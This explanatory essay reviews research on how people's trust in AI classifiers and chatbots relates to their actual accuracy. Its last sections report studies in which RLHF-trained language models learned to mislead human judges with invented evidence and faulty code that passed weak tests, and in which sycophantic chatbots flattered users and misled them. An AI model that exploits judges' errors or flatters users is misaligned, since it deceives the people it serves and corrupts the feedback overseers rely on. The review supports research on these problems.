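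The cellist was clearly right to blame herself in one case. Her classifier kept confusing two bouncing strokes, ricochet and spiccato. She re-examined her playing and found that her spiccato was too much like her ricochet. After she adjusted her technique, she trained a better model and made a better sound.

People can also blame the wrong part of a system. Another blind participant noticed that the app reported a hand in photographs where he knew there was none, which left him without much confidence in its accuracy. But the component that checked the photographs worked independently of the one that recognised snacks, so its errors were not evidence of how well the app recognised snacks.

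Participants needed 144 seconds on average to photograph each snack, against 65 seconds in an earlier study whose app did not comment on the photographs, and seven of the 12 found the process tedious. The user with the best model was only neutral about it, explaining that it "took so much work to get that small amount of performance". She was judging whether the result was worth the effort, and may still have trusted the model to recognise her snacks. This is a reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of trust, especially when the person being asked has just trained the model.

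In a preprint, Ghai and colleagues asked participants to rate whether a model's performance was due to the quality of their own input (1) or to the system's ability to learn (5). People who saw only profiles gave the system most of the credit, averaging 4.42 for both the early and the late model. People who saw explanations averaged 3.36 for the early model and 3.27 for the late one. The difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.050), and the published version omits the question.

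The researchers took the lower scores to mean that people gave themselves more of the credit. But for a model that still makes many mistakes, "due to my input" could equally mean that participants blamed themselves. The answers also did not reflect how much participants had contributed. Their 20 labels raised the early model's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points and the late model's by almost nothing, yet each group divided the credit similarly for both models. Participants could not have known this, because nobody told them how the accuracy had changed or that the late model had learned from 200 other labels.

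### Models that people build for work

Yang and colleagues interviewed 14 people who were building models for their own purposes and had no degree in machine learning, artificial intelligence, statistics or mathematics. They also interviewed 10 professional consultants, whom some of these people had hired, and collected 98 survey responses from other non-experts. None of the 14 expressed doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did.

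Almost all the non-experts judged their models by percentage accuracy alone, and most considered a model finished when the figure was good enough. None mentioned overfitting or worried about how the model would do on new data. In several cases described in the interviews, people put a model into use once its accuracy "looked good", unaware of likely problems. Such people's trust may match the accuracy they see quite closely, but that figure can be wrong. A questionnaire on trust would then add no information, because people would base their answers on the same faulty figure.

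The consultants were warier. One said that "things can go wrong with no obvious reasons". Almost all of them built checks into their projects, and they watched a model for weeks after it went into use. Nobody tested the models independently, so this caution doesn't prove that their trust was better calibrated. The interviewees were customers of machine learning services and their consultants, so the sample may include few people who had tried to build a model and given up.

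The consultants thought that clients' trust depended on how much the clients had taken part in building the model. To gain that trust, they regularly reported what they had found in the data and presented the model after each round of corrections. They also kept the algorithm explainable, even when a less explainable one would have performed better. If the consultants are right, some clients ended up with a less accurate model that they trusted more.

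This seems to conflict with the 2020 face-detection experiment, in which people who corrected a detector trusted it less. But the clients chose the problem, suggested features and interpreted the data, while participants in the experiment redrew boxes around faces that the detector had obviously missed. Clients who took part also learned things about their model that could justify more trust. The consultants' opinion does not show whether the involvement itself or this information raised trust.

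### Learners that ask questions

A system that chooses its own questions takes some control of the session away from the person. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared a robot that passively received labelled examples with three versions that asked questions. One asked only when the person invited it to, and another waited until certain conditions held. All three reached higher final accuracy than the passive robot, with fewer labels. People also preferred them and found them more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach.

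Here people had a better opinion of the learners that were better, unlike in the dog-breed experiment, where opinions differed but expected accuracy did not. It is unclear whether people noticed the faster learning or just liked being asked. Testing a robot that asked the same questions but learned no faster could separate these explanations. People complained about constant questions and were happier with a robot that asked less often but learned at the same speed, which suggests that control matters in its own right.

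The type of question a system asks can also affect people's opinion of it. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* distinguishes questions about labels, demonstrations and features. A program sorting Ruth's letters could ask her whether a certain letter is private, ask her for an example of a private letter, or ask whether the letterhead matters. According to Ghai and colleagues' summary of this research, people were more receptive to questions about features and thought robots that asked such questions were more intelligent. A designer could therefore make a robot seem more capable by changing its questions, even if it learned no more from the answers.

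Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz argue in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* that active learning is inherently transparent because each question the model asks reveals where it is uncertain. A teacher can use this to decide what to explain next, as long as she does not mistake the examples the model asks about for typical ones.

Perceived collaboration differs from intelligence, engagement and ease of teaching. In the dog-breed experiment, query policy had no detectable effect on perceived collaboration, but the learner did not use anyone's labels. When a model does learn from people's input, researchers can compare how much people think their input mattered with how much it raised the model's accuracy.

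The experiment by Ghai and colleagues comes close to this, because participants' labels helped the early model a great deal and the late one hardly at all. Participants rated the work almost equally engaging with both models (4.38 and 4.29 out of 5 among those who saw only profiles). If perceived collaboration follows the same pattern, people could feel just as involved in training that doesn't improve the model, but this is a guess, because the survey had no question about collaboration.

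### Filters built from labels, rules or prompts

Instead of labelling examples to build a classifier, people can now describe what they want and have a large language model sort the inputs. In their study of YouTube comment filters, Wang and colleagues compared this method, called prompting, with labelling examples and with writing rules, such as hiding every comment that contains a certain word.

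Prompting generally produced better filters more quickly. The filters were better mainly in recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter catches. Precision, the share of hidden comments that really were unwanted, was similar for all three methods. Overall accuracy can obscure the difference between these measures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are unwanted. One filter hides 50 comments, 40 of them unwanted, and another hides 100, 80 of them unwanted. Both have 80% precision, but recall is 40% for the first and 80% for the second. Their accuracies are 93% and 96%, and a filter that hid nothing would score 90%.

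The method with the best results was not always the one people found easiest. When participants had a preference they could recognise but not define, they found labelling the easiest way to express it. Rules gave them more control and made it clearer what the filter would do. People who wrote prompts often imitated the other two methods, pasting in comments the filter had got wrong or phrasing their prompts like rules. Language models have improved a great deal since this 2024 comparison, which has probably increased prompting's performance advantage but may not have made vague preferences any easier to put into words.

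Someone could reasonably trust a weaker filter more for a particular purpose. A person who has written five rules knows which comments they will hide and can guess what they will miss, so she can tell when to rely on them, even if they catch fewer unwanted comments than a prompted filter. She may have to read many of a prompted filter's decisions before she knows where it fails. Once a filter is in use, she will see the unwanted comments it let through but not the harmless ones it hid, so her impression will reflect its recall much more than its precision.

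Performance is also harder to measure for a personal filter, because the right answer depends on what the user wants to hide. Her preferences may change as she reads more comments, so a test based on labels she gave at the start could mark a good filter as wrong. It would be better to have her label new comments at the end, without seeing the filter's decisions.

Having her label some comments twice would show how consistent she is. Suppose her two sets of labels match on 90% of the comments, and that in each set the same share of labels, *e*, departs from her settled preference, independently of the other set. The two sets then differ on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the comments. Setting this to 0.1 gives *e* of about 0.05, so even a filter that captured her preference perfectly would match either set on only about 95% of the comments.

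## Why equally accurate classifiers earn different trust

People who train a classifier change its accuracy while forming an opinion of it, so it is hard to tell what shapes their opinion. Experiments with classifiers that take no feedback avoid this problem because researchers can hold accuracy constant and vary something else, such as which examples the classifier gets wrong, or vary accuracy and see whether trust changes too.

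### Which examples the classifier gets wrong

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, 225 people reviewed labels on 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket. Each description was about only one of these, so every sentence had a correct label, even if it could describe either. Another 54 people had each classified some of the sentences beforehand to measure their difficulty. Everyone who saw the easy sentence "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" knew it described a jacket. About 70–80% of the people who saw each difficult sentence labelled it correctly. The figure was 40–60% for sentences the researchers called impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", which described a laptop.

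The researchers wrote the outputs of five fictional classifiers and showed each to 45 people. Four classifiers labelled the same mixture of ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences, and the fifth labelled 30 easy ones. Participants marked each label as correct or incorrect, without learning the right answer, and finally estimated how many of the 30 labels had been correct.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Agreement | Perceived accuracy |
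|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors, on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| 8 errors, on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| 8 errors, on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| No errors, mixed sentences | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| No errors, easy sentences | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The three classifiers with 73% accuracy differed by 12 points in perceived accuracy. Participants also rated performance higher for the one that failed on impossible sentences (5.87 out of 7) than for the one that failed on easy sentences (5.29). Perceived accuracy rises with agreement in every row of the table but is a poor guide to actual accuracy. On the mixed sentences, a perfect classifier seemed only 4 points more accurate than one that got eight impossible sentences wrong.

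People probably missed many of this classifier's mistakes on the impossible sentences, rather than forgiving them. They accepted 67% of its labels on those sentences, although eight of the ten were wrong. The researchers compare this with the 20% that people would accept if they rejected every error. But people could only do that if they knew the answers, and someone guessing would agree with the classifier about half the time. The 17 points above that may come from giving the classifier the benefit of the doubt, which some participants reported doing. One described a label they had rejected as "just my opinion and not definitely incorrect".

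The averages don't support the researchers' further suggestion that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily and so weigh more in the final estimate. If they did, people's estimates should have fallen furthest below their agreement when the mistakes were on easy sentences, but that was the only condition in which the estimate was higher than agreement. Errors that people have to correct themselves may be more memorable, but the results here seem to be explained well enough by people recognising the errors on easy sentences and missing many of the others.

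In the dog-breed experiment, wrong labels, disagreement and difficulty all increased together. The experiment with the two perfect classifiers helps to interpret that result because it had no wrong labels. Difficult sentences still lowered perceived accuracy by 13 points, although disagreement increased too. Someone who answers an active learner's queries could therefore underrate even a perfect classifier if the queries are hard for people. However, the experiment with the perfect classifiers didn't measure trust, and participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels.

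### How serious a mistake is, and when it happens

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, however much harm it could do. Freel, Pias and colleagues tested whether people also weigh mistakes equally in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025). Their 364 participants imagined being military operators checking for security risks or social media moderators protecting teenagers from harmful content. They reviewed 14 classified images and saw the correct label after each one.

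For most participants, the classifier made one mistake, labelling something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or minor, according to ratings by an earlier group, and came on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. The remaining participants saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated their trust on 12 items, which were averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

| | Mistake first | Mistake at random | Mistake last | No mistake |
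|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

The two groups in the last column saw no mistakes, so severity could not have caused the 0.14 difference between them, which gives an idea of how much the averages vary by chance. A minor mistake had no visible effect on trust, but a severe one lowered it, most of all when it came just before the questionnaire.

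Severity and timing both had significant main effects (p = 0.039 and p < 0.001), but the timing result partly reflects whether participants saw a mistake at all. Among those who did, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047). The effect of severity was small. The paper reports an effect size of 0.04, but its sums of squares imply about 0.01, meaning severity explained roughly 1% of the variation in trust that the other factors did not explain.

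Freel and colleagues found significant differences between individual groups only in the military setting, and conclude that people were less forgiving there. But compared with no mistake, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting. The second difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, though its uncorrected p-value would be about 0.003 if the correction covered all 120 possible pairs of groups. Direct tests of whether the effects of severity or timing depended on the setting were not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that severe late mistakes lower trust than that they do so only when the stakes are high.

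A user can reasonably trust one of two equally accurate classifiers less if its mistakes do more harm. For example, two spam filters might each misfile 7 of 100 emails. The first misfiles seven newsletters, which each take the user a minute to find. The second misfiles six newsletters and a job offer, and the user would consider losing the offer as bad as losing an eight-hour day. The expected loss per 100 emails is then 7 minutes for the first filter and 486 minutes (6 + 480) for the second. One participant said a classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

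The timing of a mistake is harder to justify as a reason for distrust. If a classifier is fixed, an error on the last image is no more informative than the same error on the first. Recent outputs deserve more weight when a classifier is still being trained, because the older ones came from an earlier version. People used to systems that change might apply the same rule to one that doesn't.

Early errors can also do more damage than late ones. In the insect study by Nourani and colleagues, experienced participants gave lower accuracy estimates when the errors came early. But they saw long runs of errors, whereas the participants in this experiment saw at most one error. Thirteen correct labels can restore a good impression after a single early mistake, but 20 wrong labels in a row may convince an expert that the system is hopeless.

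### Working with an AI that detects lies

People may also place no more trust in a more accurate system because they can't tell that it is more accurate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for the Detection of Deceptive Speech* (Tutul, Chaspari and colleagues, 2023), 37 people listened to 40 recorded answers to questions about the speaker's life and decided which answers were lies. An AI also judged each recording and showed how features such as pitch and pauses had influenced its verdict. Participants did not rate whether the AI itself seemed deceptive.

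Nineteen people worked with a strong AI that got 25 of the 40 recordings right, and 18 people worked with a weak one that got 18 right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 after every eight recordings. Neither trust in the AI nor agreement with it differed significantly between the groups. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more.

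Tutul and colleagues suspect that the difference between the AIs was too small. It was 17.5 percentage points, which is larger than some differences that people noticed in other experiments. But participants never learned whether an answer had been a lie, and people are poor at judging this for themselves, with an accuracy of 56.75% according to the paper. By the formula for agreement with independent errors, each percentage point of AI accuracy then adds only 2 × 0.5675 − 1 = 0.135 points of agreement. A listener who decided independently would agree with the strong AI only 2.4 percentage points more often than with the weak one, or on about one more recording in 40.

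Trust ratings were only weakly associated with agreement with the AI. In a statistical model that gave each person their own baseline, trust was higher after sets of recordings on which the person had agreed more with the AI. The paper calls this association significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The estimated slope was 0.107, so if agreement ran from 0 to 1, as the published equation suggests, trust would be only about a tenth of a point higher with complete agreement than with none. The direction of the association fits other evidence that people judge a system by whether it agrees with them, but this study adds little to it.

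### Evidence that trust follows accuracy

Trust followed accuracy much more closely when people learned the right answer every time. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) reports a smaller predecessor of the glass-factory experiment with seven warning systems. The 21 participants worked with four systems that were 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, for 30 trials each. After every trial, they saw whether the glass was faulty and rated their trust.

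By the last five trials, the systems ranked in the same order by average trust as by accuracy. The correlation was 0.9996, but it is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only four averages. The researchers also rescaled each person's ratings, as they did in the later experiment, so the correlation does not show that people trusted any system by the right amount. Everyone started with the perfect system, which may have made the other systems' faults more noticeable. Still, the differences in trust were far too large to be due to chance.

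In the same experiment, one failure lowered trust by 0.17, while four successes in a row raised it by only 0.20. Failures caused smaller drops as people gained experience with a system. Yu and colleagues recorded these drops immediately after each failure. Freel and colleagues, who found that a late mistake did the most damage, used a questionnaire at the end, which also reflects any recovery. Both findings can be true, because an early mistake can cause a larger drop but have less effect on trust by the end.

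*Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018) appears to analyse the same data, since its main test of trust gives an identical result, F(3,80) = 27.03. It therefore doesn't independently confirm that result, but it adds two findings, one of which concerns reliance. Average trust in the 70% system fell to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet people still followed each of the four systems more than 90% of the time. This was sensible, because they had no other information about the glass and even the worst system was better than guessing. So people can trust one system much less than another and still have good reason to follow both.

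The average trust ratings also combined two different patterns. The researchers split the 21 participants into two groups by their final trust ratings. In the larger group, of 13 people, average final trust in the three imperfect systems ranged from 0.08 to 0.73 and rose with accuracy. Among the other eight, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 and did not follow the order of accuracy. The split does not prove that there are two types of user, because any method that sorts people by their ratings will produce groups with different ratings. But it shows that the near-perfect correlation held for the averages and not for every person.

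People can also respond to accuracy without being told the right answers if they can recognise mistakes. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to judge whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's labels. Earlier annotators had all agreed about every tweet, so participants could probably judge most of them. The classifiers were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some highlighted the four words that had most influenced the label, some highlighted four random words, and others gave no explanation. The table gives the average trust of the 286 valid participants on a scale from 1 to 5.

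| Accuracy | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, but trust did not fall in proportion to accuracy. Without explanations, trust fell by 0.4 points when accuracy dropped from 97% to 76%, and by only another 0.6 when accuracy dropped to 3%. The worst classifier was in one sense as useful as the best, since reversing its labels would have made them right 97% of the time. Participants still rated it much less predictable than the best one.

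Explanations also changed how much people trusted equally accurate classifiers. At 76% accuracy, highlighting random words lowered trust by 0.4 points, as much as the drop in accuracy from 97% to 76% did. Highlighting the words that influenced the classifier did not lower trust at that accuracy. At 97%, each kind of highlighting lowered trust by 0.3 points, perhaps because even the words that influenced the classifier looked like odd reasons to a person.

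People's use of the labels did not always match this pattern. Those who saw the 97% classifier with truthful highlights reported less trust than those who saw no highlights, yet they switched more often from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one (36% of opportunities against 6%). These percentages are very uncertain because the classifier made at most about one mistake per person and each condition had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues also call this behavioural measure ambiguous.

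### Stated and observed accuracy

People can also trust two equally accurate classifiers differently if they are told different accuracy figures. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, distinguish a model's stated accuracy, measured on held-out data, from the accuracy people observe when they use it. In large randomised experiments, they measured trust by questionnaire and by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could depend on the accuracy people observed.

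It makes sense to use both the reported accuracy and the accuracy a user observes, weighting each according to where it comes from. Suppose a developer tells Ruth that a classifier got 180 of 200 test letters right, and she then sees it get 16 of 20 right. If her letters resemble the test letters, she should pool the results, which gives 196 out of 220, or 89%, so her own experience should hardly change her opinion.

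If she sees only 12 of 20 right, pooling no longer makes sense. A classifier that was 90% accurate on her letters would do that badly in only about one in 2,400 samples of 20. Her letters probably differ from the test letters, in which case her own experience is the better guide. A fall in trust after a disappointing trial can therefore be an overreaction to a few unlucky examples or a correct response to a misleading test. A study that measures only the change in trust can't distinguish these cases.

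A stated accuracy figure is most useful to people who can't recognise errors themselves. In the speed-dating experiments by Lu and Yin, people judged a model by whether it agreed with them until they learned how accurate it had been. The listeners who worked with the lie detector never received such a figure.

### How much of the difference people can see

The main experiments differ in the size of the accuracy gap, in how people could recognise errors, and in how many outputs they saw.

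| Experiment | Range of accuracy | How people could recognise errors | Outputs per system | Difference in rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, glass inspection | 70–100% | Right answer after each trial | 30 | Clear |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, tweets | 3–97% | Their own judgement, on clear cases | 15 | Clear |
| Freel and colleagues, images | 93–100% | Right answer after each image | 14 | Only after severe errors |
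| Tutul and colleagues, lies | 45–62.5% | Their own judgement, little better than chance | 40 | None detected |

The number of outputs people saw does not explain the pattern, since trust differed least in the experiment where they saw the most. The size of the accuracy gap explains some of it, but the gap between the two lie detectors was almost as large as the gap between the 97% and 76% tweet classifiers, which did affect trust.

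A better predictor is how much of the accuracy gap people could see. With feedback, they can see all of it. Without feedback, someone who judges a classifier by how often it agrees with them sees only the difference in agreement. If people were right about 95% of the tweets, then by the formula used for the lie detectors, the 21-point gap between the two better classifiers would appear as 19 points, while the 17.5-point gap between the lie detectors appears as only 2.4 points.

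The smaller the visible gap between two classifiers, the more outputs a person also needs to see to tell which is better. Suppose someone with perfect memory compared equal numbers of recordings from the strong and weak lie detectors. To have a 95% chance of the strong one looking better, she would need about 43 recordings from each if she were told the correct answers, and about 2,400 if she were not. Showing people a few dozen more recordings would have made little difference, but telling them the answers could have made a large one.

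This account also fits the experiment by Ghai and colleagues. Participants got no feedback and, without explanations, trusted the more accurate model no more than the weaker one. However, the experiments in the table also differed in their tasks, in their trust scales and in whether each person used one system or several. No experiment has varied the gap, the feedback and the number of outputs together.

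People who train a classifier usually have to notice a smaller gap than most of these, because one round of training may improve accuracy by only a few points. Suppose Ruth, who is right about 95% of letters, judges 50 fresh letters before and after an update that raises her classifier's accuracy from 78% to 83%. On average, her agreement with the classifier would rise by 4.5 points, or about two letters in 50. But about a third of the time, chance alone would lead her to agree with the improved classifier no more often than with the old one.

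## What a trust rating can show about an AI system

Chance can hide a small improvement from one person like Ruth, but averaging the ratings of a thousand users would remove most of that chance variation. A developer who has such ratings and no labelled test set might therefore reason as follows:

1. The users have seen the system work.
2. Seeing a system work reveals how accurate it is.
3. Users report what they have seen.
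4. So high average trust shows that the system is good.

### From high trust to a good system

Users rate a system after seeing only some of its outputs, which may not be typical. In half of the sessions in Tegen and colleagues' cat-and-dog experiment, users saw only the images the classifier was unsure about. Averaging ratings from more people would not correct for this, because it reduces random differences between users but not an error they all share.

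People can judge a system's accuracy from its outputs only if they can recognise errors. The inspectors in the imaginary glass factory learned the right answers, and their average trust followed the system's accuracy. Average trust did not detectably follow accuracy among the people who listened for lies, who never learned the right answers.

A trust rating can reflect more than the number of errors a user saw. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, trust also depended on how severe a mistake was. This information can be useful, but it makes a rating a less exact guide to accuracy.

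Users' trust ratings could show at most that one system was better than another, even if the users saw typical outputs, recognised every error and based their ratings on nothing else.

Developers could make the argument's premises true by showing people a random sample of outputs, telling them the right answers and having everyone rate several systems. The ratings would then probably rank the systems correctly, but a developer who knows the right answers can calculate each system's accuracy directly. The argument is most useful where the user is the best judge of the result, as with the cellist who noticed faults in her classifiers that cross-validation had missed.

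### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define a system as trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it can keep that contract. A contract is some stated thing that people expect of the system, such as labeling letters correctly or treating two groups of loan applicants alike. People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or not trust one that is.

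Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its attractive interface. This trust is unwarranted, even if the model performs well every time the user relies on it, because it would stay the same if someone replaced the model behind the interface with a worse one. Trust and accuracy could still rise together across many products, since companies with large budgets may build both better interfaces and better models.

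Jacovi and colleagues describe a test based on this definition. Researchers measure trust, change how well the system performs, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted.

The test needs a comparison group because ratings may drift for reasons other than a change in accuracy. Suppose two groups of archivists each give a classifier an average rating of 5.2. The researchers then secretly reduce its accuracy from 80% to 60% for the first group only. After another session, the first group's average falls to 4.6 and the second group's falls to 5.0. Only 0.4 of the first group's 0.6-point drop therefore comes from the lower accuracy.

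A trust rating that stays the same after the system changes is harder to interpret. People may have trusted the interface all along, or they may have been unable to see the change. In the second case, they might still lose trust after a failure they recognised.

In the dog-breed experiment, Iuzzolino and colleagues kept the classifier's expected accuracy the same and changed the training images. Trust still differed, so something other than the classifier's ability affected it. Ability may also affect trust, but this experiment can't show whether it does because the researchers didn't vary it.

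The contract also affects how researchers should word their questions. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss but whose errors follow a pattern. A user who learns the pattern can rely on the model for the cases it handles well. If the only questionnaire item is "I trust this classifier", this user could reasonably give a high rating based on those cases or a low one based on the model as a whole.

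### Whether to stop collecting ratings

Trust ratings can be useful even when they don't match an AI system's accuracy, and there is plenty of evidence that they often don't. Researchers can't find out whether people trust a system too much without measuring their trust. A developer might also learn from ratings that users are about to give up on a classifier that works, which matters because an accurate system does no good if people refuse to use it.

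People's trust in a system is more weakly linked to their dependence on it than many researchers have assumed. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, their term for using a system or acting on its recommendations, and found a low average correlation across people. There is still some reason to expect a link, since Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance particularly when a system is too complex for people to understand fully.

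An earlier version of the review, in Patton's (2023) dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, includes 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in use. At that average, if scores are roughly bell-shaped, whichever of two randomly chosen people reports more trust will use the system more about 55% of the time.

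Noisy questionnaires can't explain why the correlation between trust and use is only 0.15. If both measures had a reliability of only 0.65, correcting for this would raise the correlation to 0.23. The highest correlation in the review came from six people, and one at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in nine.

However, trust and use can respond to the same things even if they are only weakly correlated across people. People in the same experiment usually work with similar systems, so differences in their ratings may mostly reflect how readily they trust machines in general. Patton and Wickens looked separately at experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that higher reliability raised both trust and use, but trust rose twice as fast. If average trust rose after a real improvement, a developer could therefore expect somewhat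 more use, but could not tell which users would change their behaviour.

The correlation is weak partly because people compare the system with themselves. In one of Patton's own experiments, a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in their own ability. Ruth may give her classifier a 6 and still sort every letter by hand, because she would give herself a 7. Her trust rating would probably better predict what she will do if she were also asked how confident she is in her own sorting.

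Most of this evidence concerns systems that experimenters gave people to use for about an hour. Ratings might be better or worse at predicting whether someone adopts a system or is still using it six months later. In the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust a model greatly increased the share who chose it but hardly affected their stated confidence in it. It is plausible that ratings predict adoption, but anyone relying on this should check which users keep using the system.

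Trust can also matter when people have no choice about using a system. Patton points out that people who must rely on automation they don't trust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, which leaves less attention for other work. A record of how often people used the system would not show these effects.

### Whether behaviour should replace ratings

Given these problems with questionnaires, it may seem better to record what people do with a system's outputs. Their choices determine the result, so someone who overrates a classifier does no harm until they accept a wrong label. A record of these choices also does not depend on how people interpret the word "trust".

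But the same behaviour can have different causes. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did four simulated flying tasks at once. They could hand each task to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, and they rated their trust on the Jian scale after each trial.

The trust ratings did not predict how much the aviators used the automation. The aviators were more likely to hand over the two tasks that changed continuously, and to follow the system's prompts to switch automation on when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could reliably detect only correlations across people of about 0.6 or stronger, so its result is compatible with the average correlation of 0.15. The study gives better evidence that task type and workload affected behaviour.

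Suppose two archivists each accept 90% of a classifier's labels, one because she trusts it and the other because she has a deadline. Their records look the same, but a questionnaire could show which of them trusts the classifier, and they will probably behave differently once the deadline has passed.

Nor does an acceptance rate reveal how good the system is. If *m* is the system's accuracy, *r* the share of right outputs that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong ones that they accept, then

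acceptance = m·r + (1 − m)·w.

If people accept more of a system's answers than before, it could mean that the system has become more accurate, that people have become better at recognising its right answers, or that they now miss more of its errors.

The case for measuring behaviour is much stronger if researchers have an answer key and report *r* and *w* separately. With two categories, *r*, *w* and the system's accuracy determine how good the final labels are, so researchers who want to know only the quality of the labels don't need a trust scale. Ratings can still help explain why people accepted the labels and what they might do in other circumstances.

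Eye movements have been suggested as a compromise, because people who trust a system may check it less. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people watched the automation, and considers such monitoring perhaps the best behavioural measure of trust. But that average combines only three correlations from 41 people, so it justifies further research but not yet replacing questionnaires.

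### When approval is the training signal

People's opinions can measure a finished system or one that learns from labels. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also use people's opinions of the outputs to train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

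If judges were always right, higher approval would mean better answers. When judges make mistakes, approval can also rise because wrong answers become more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. Approval would rise to 70% if the model's accuracy rose to 60%, or if its wrong answers became convincing enough for judges to approve 50% of them, so training on approval alone rewards both changes equally.

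Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provided early evidence that this happens in practice. They trained fairly small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether the model had been trained yet, and they earned more for correct judgements.

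| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, readers approved more than half of these wrong answers after the model's training, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

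The judges' comments suggest how the models became more convincing. On the reading task, the trained model invented better-sounding evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests the students tried, and its code was harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

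The programming result is less direct than the reading results because the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, after observing that students tended to check programs this way. When they rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from imperfect judgements rather than reinforcement learning itself.

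Wen and colleagues did not measure trust, their models were much weaker than current ones, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. Still, their results show that when developers train a model on approval, a later rise in approval is weaker evidence of improvement, because training may have taught the model to exploit the judges' mistakes. A classifier with a fixed set of labels does not have this problem.

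### Trust in chatbots that flatter

People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. According to Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become excessively sycophantic. The company blamed a new training signal derived from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

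Bo and colleagues tested whether users notice such behaviour. They asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to repair two faulty models, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot supported the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students performed worse with the agreeable chatbot. They relied on both chatbots to a similar degree, but they followed unhelpful advice more often when using the agreeable one.

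Yet the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. An experiment of this size could miss a moderate difference in ratings, but one that matched the difference in performance should have been easier to detect. The students knew too little about the task to recognise bad advice, so they had no good way to tell which chatbot was better. The people listening for lies were in much the same position.

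People have also reported more trust in a model that flatters them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being someone an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. They then read advice that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

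In the third experiment, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated it higher for competence (by 0.43 points on a 0 to 7 scale) and integrity (by 0.45), and were more inclined to use it again. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, people also trusted the flattering advice more, although it contradicted the forum's judgement.

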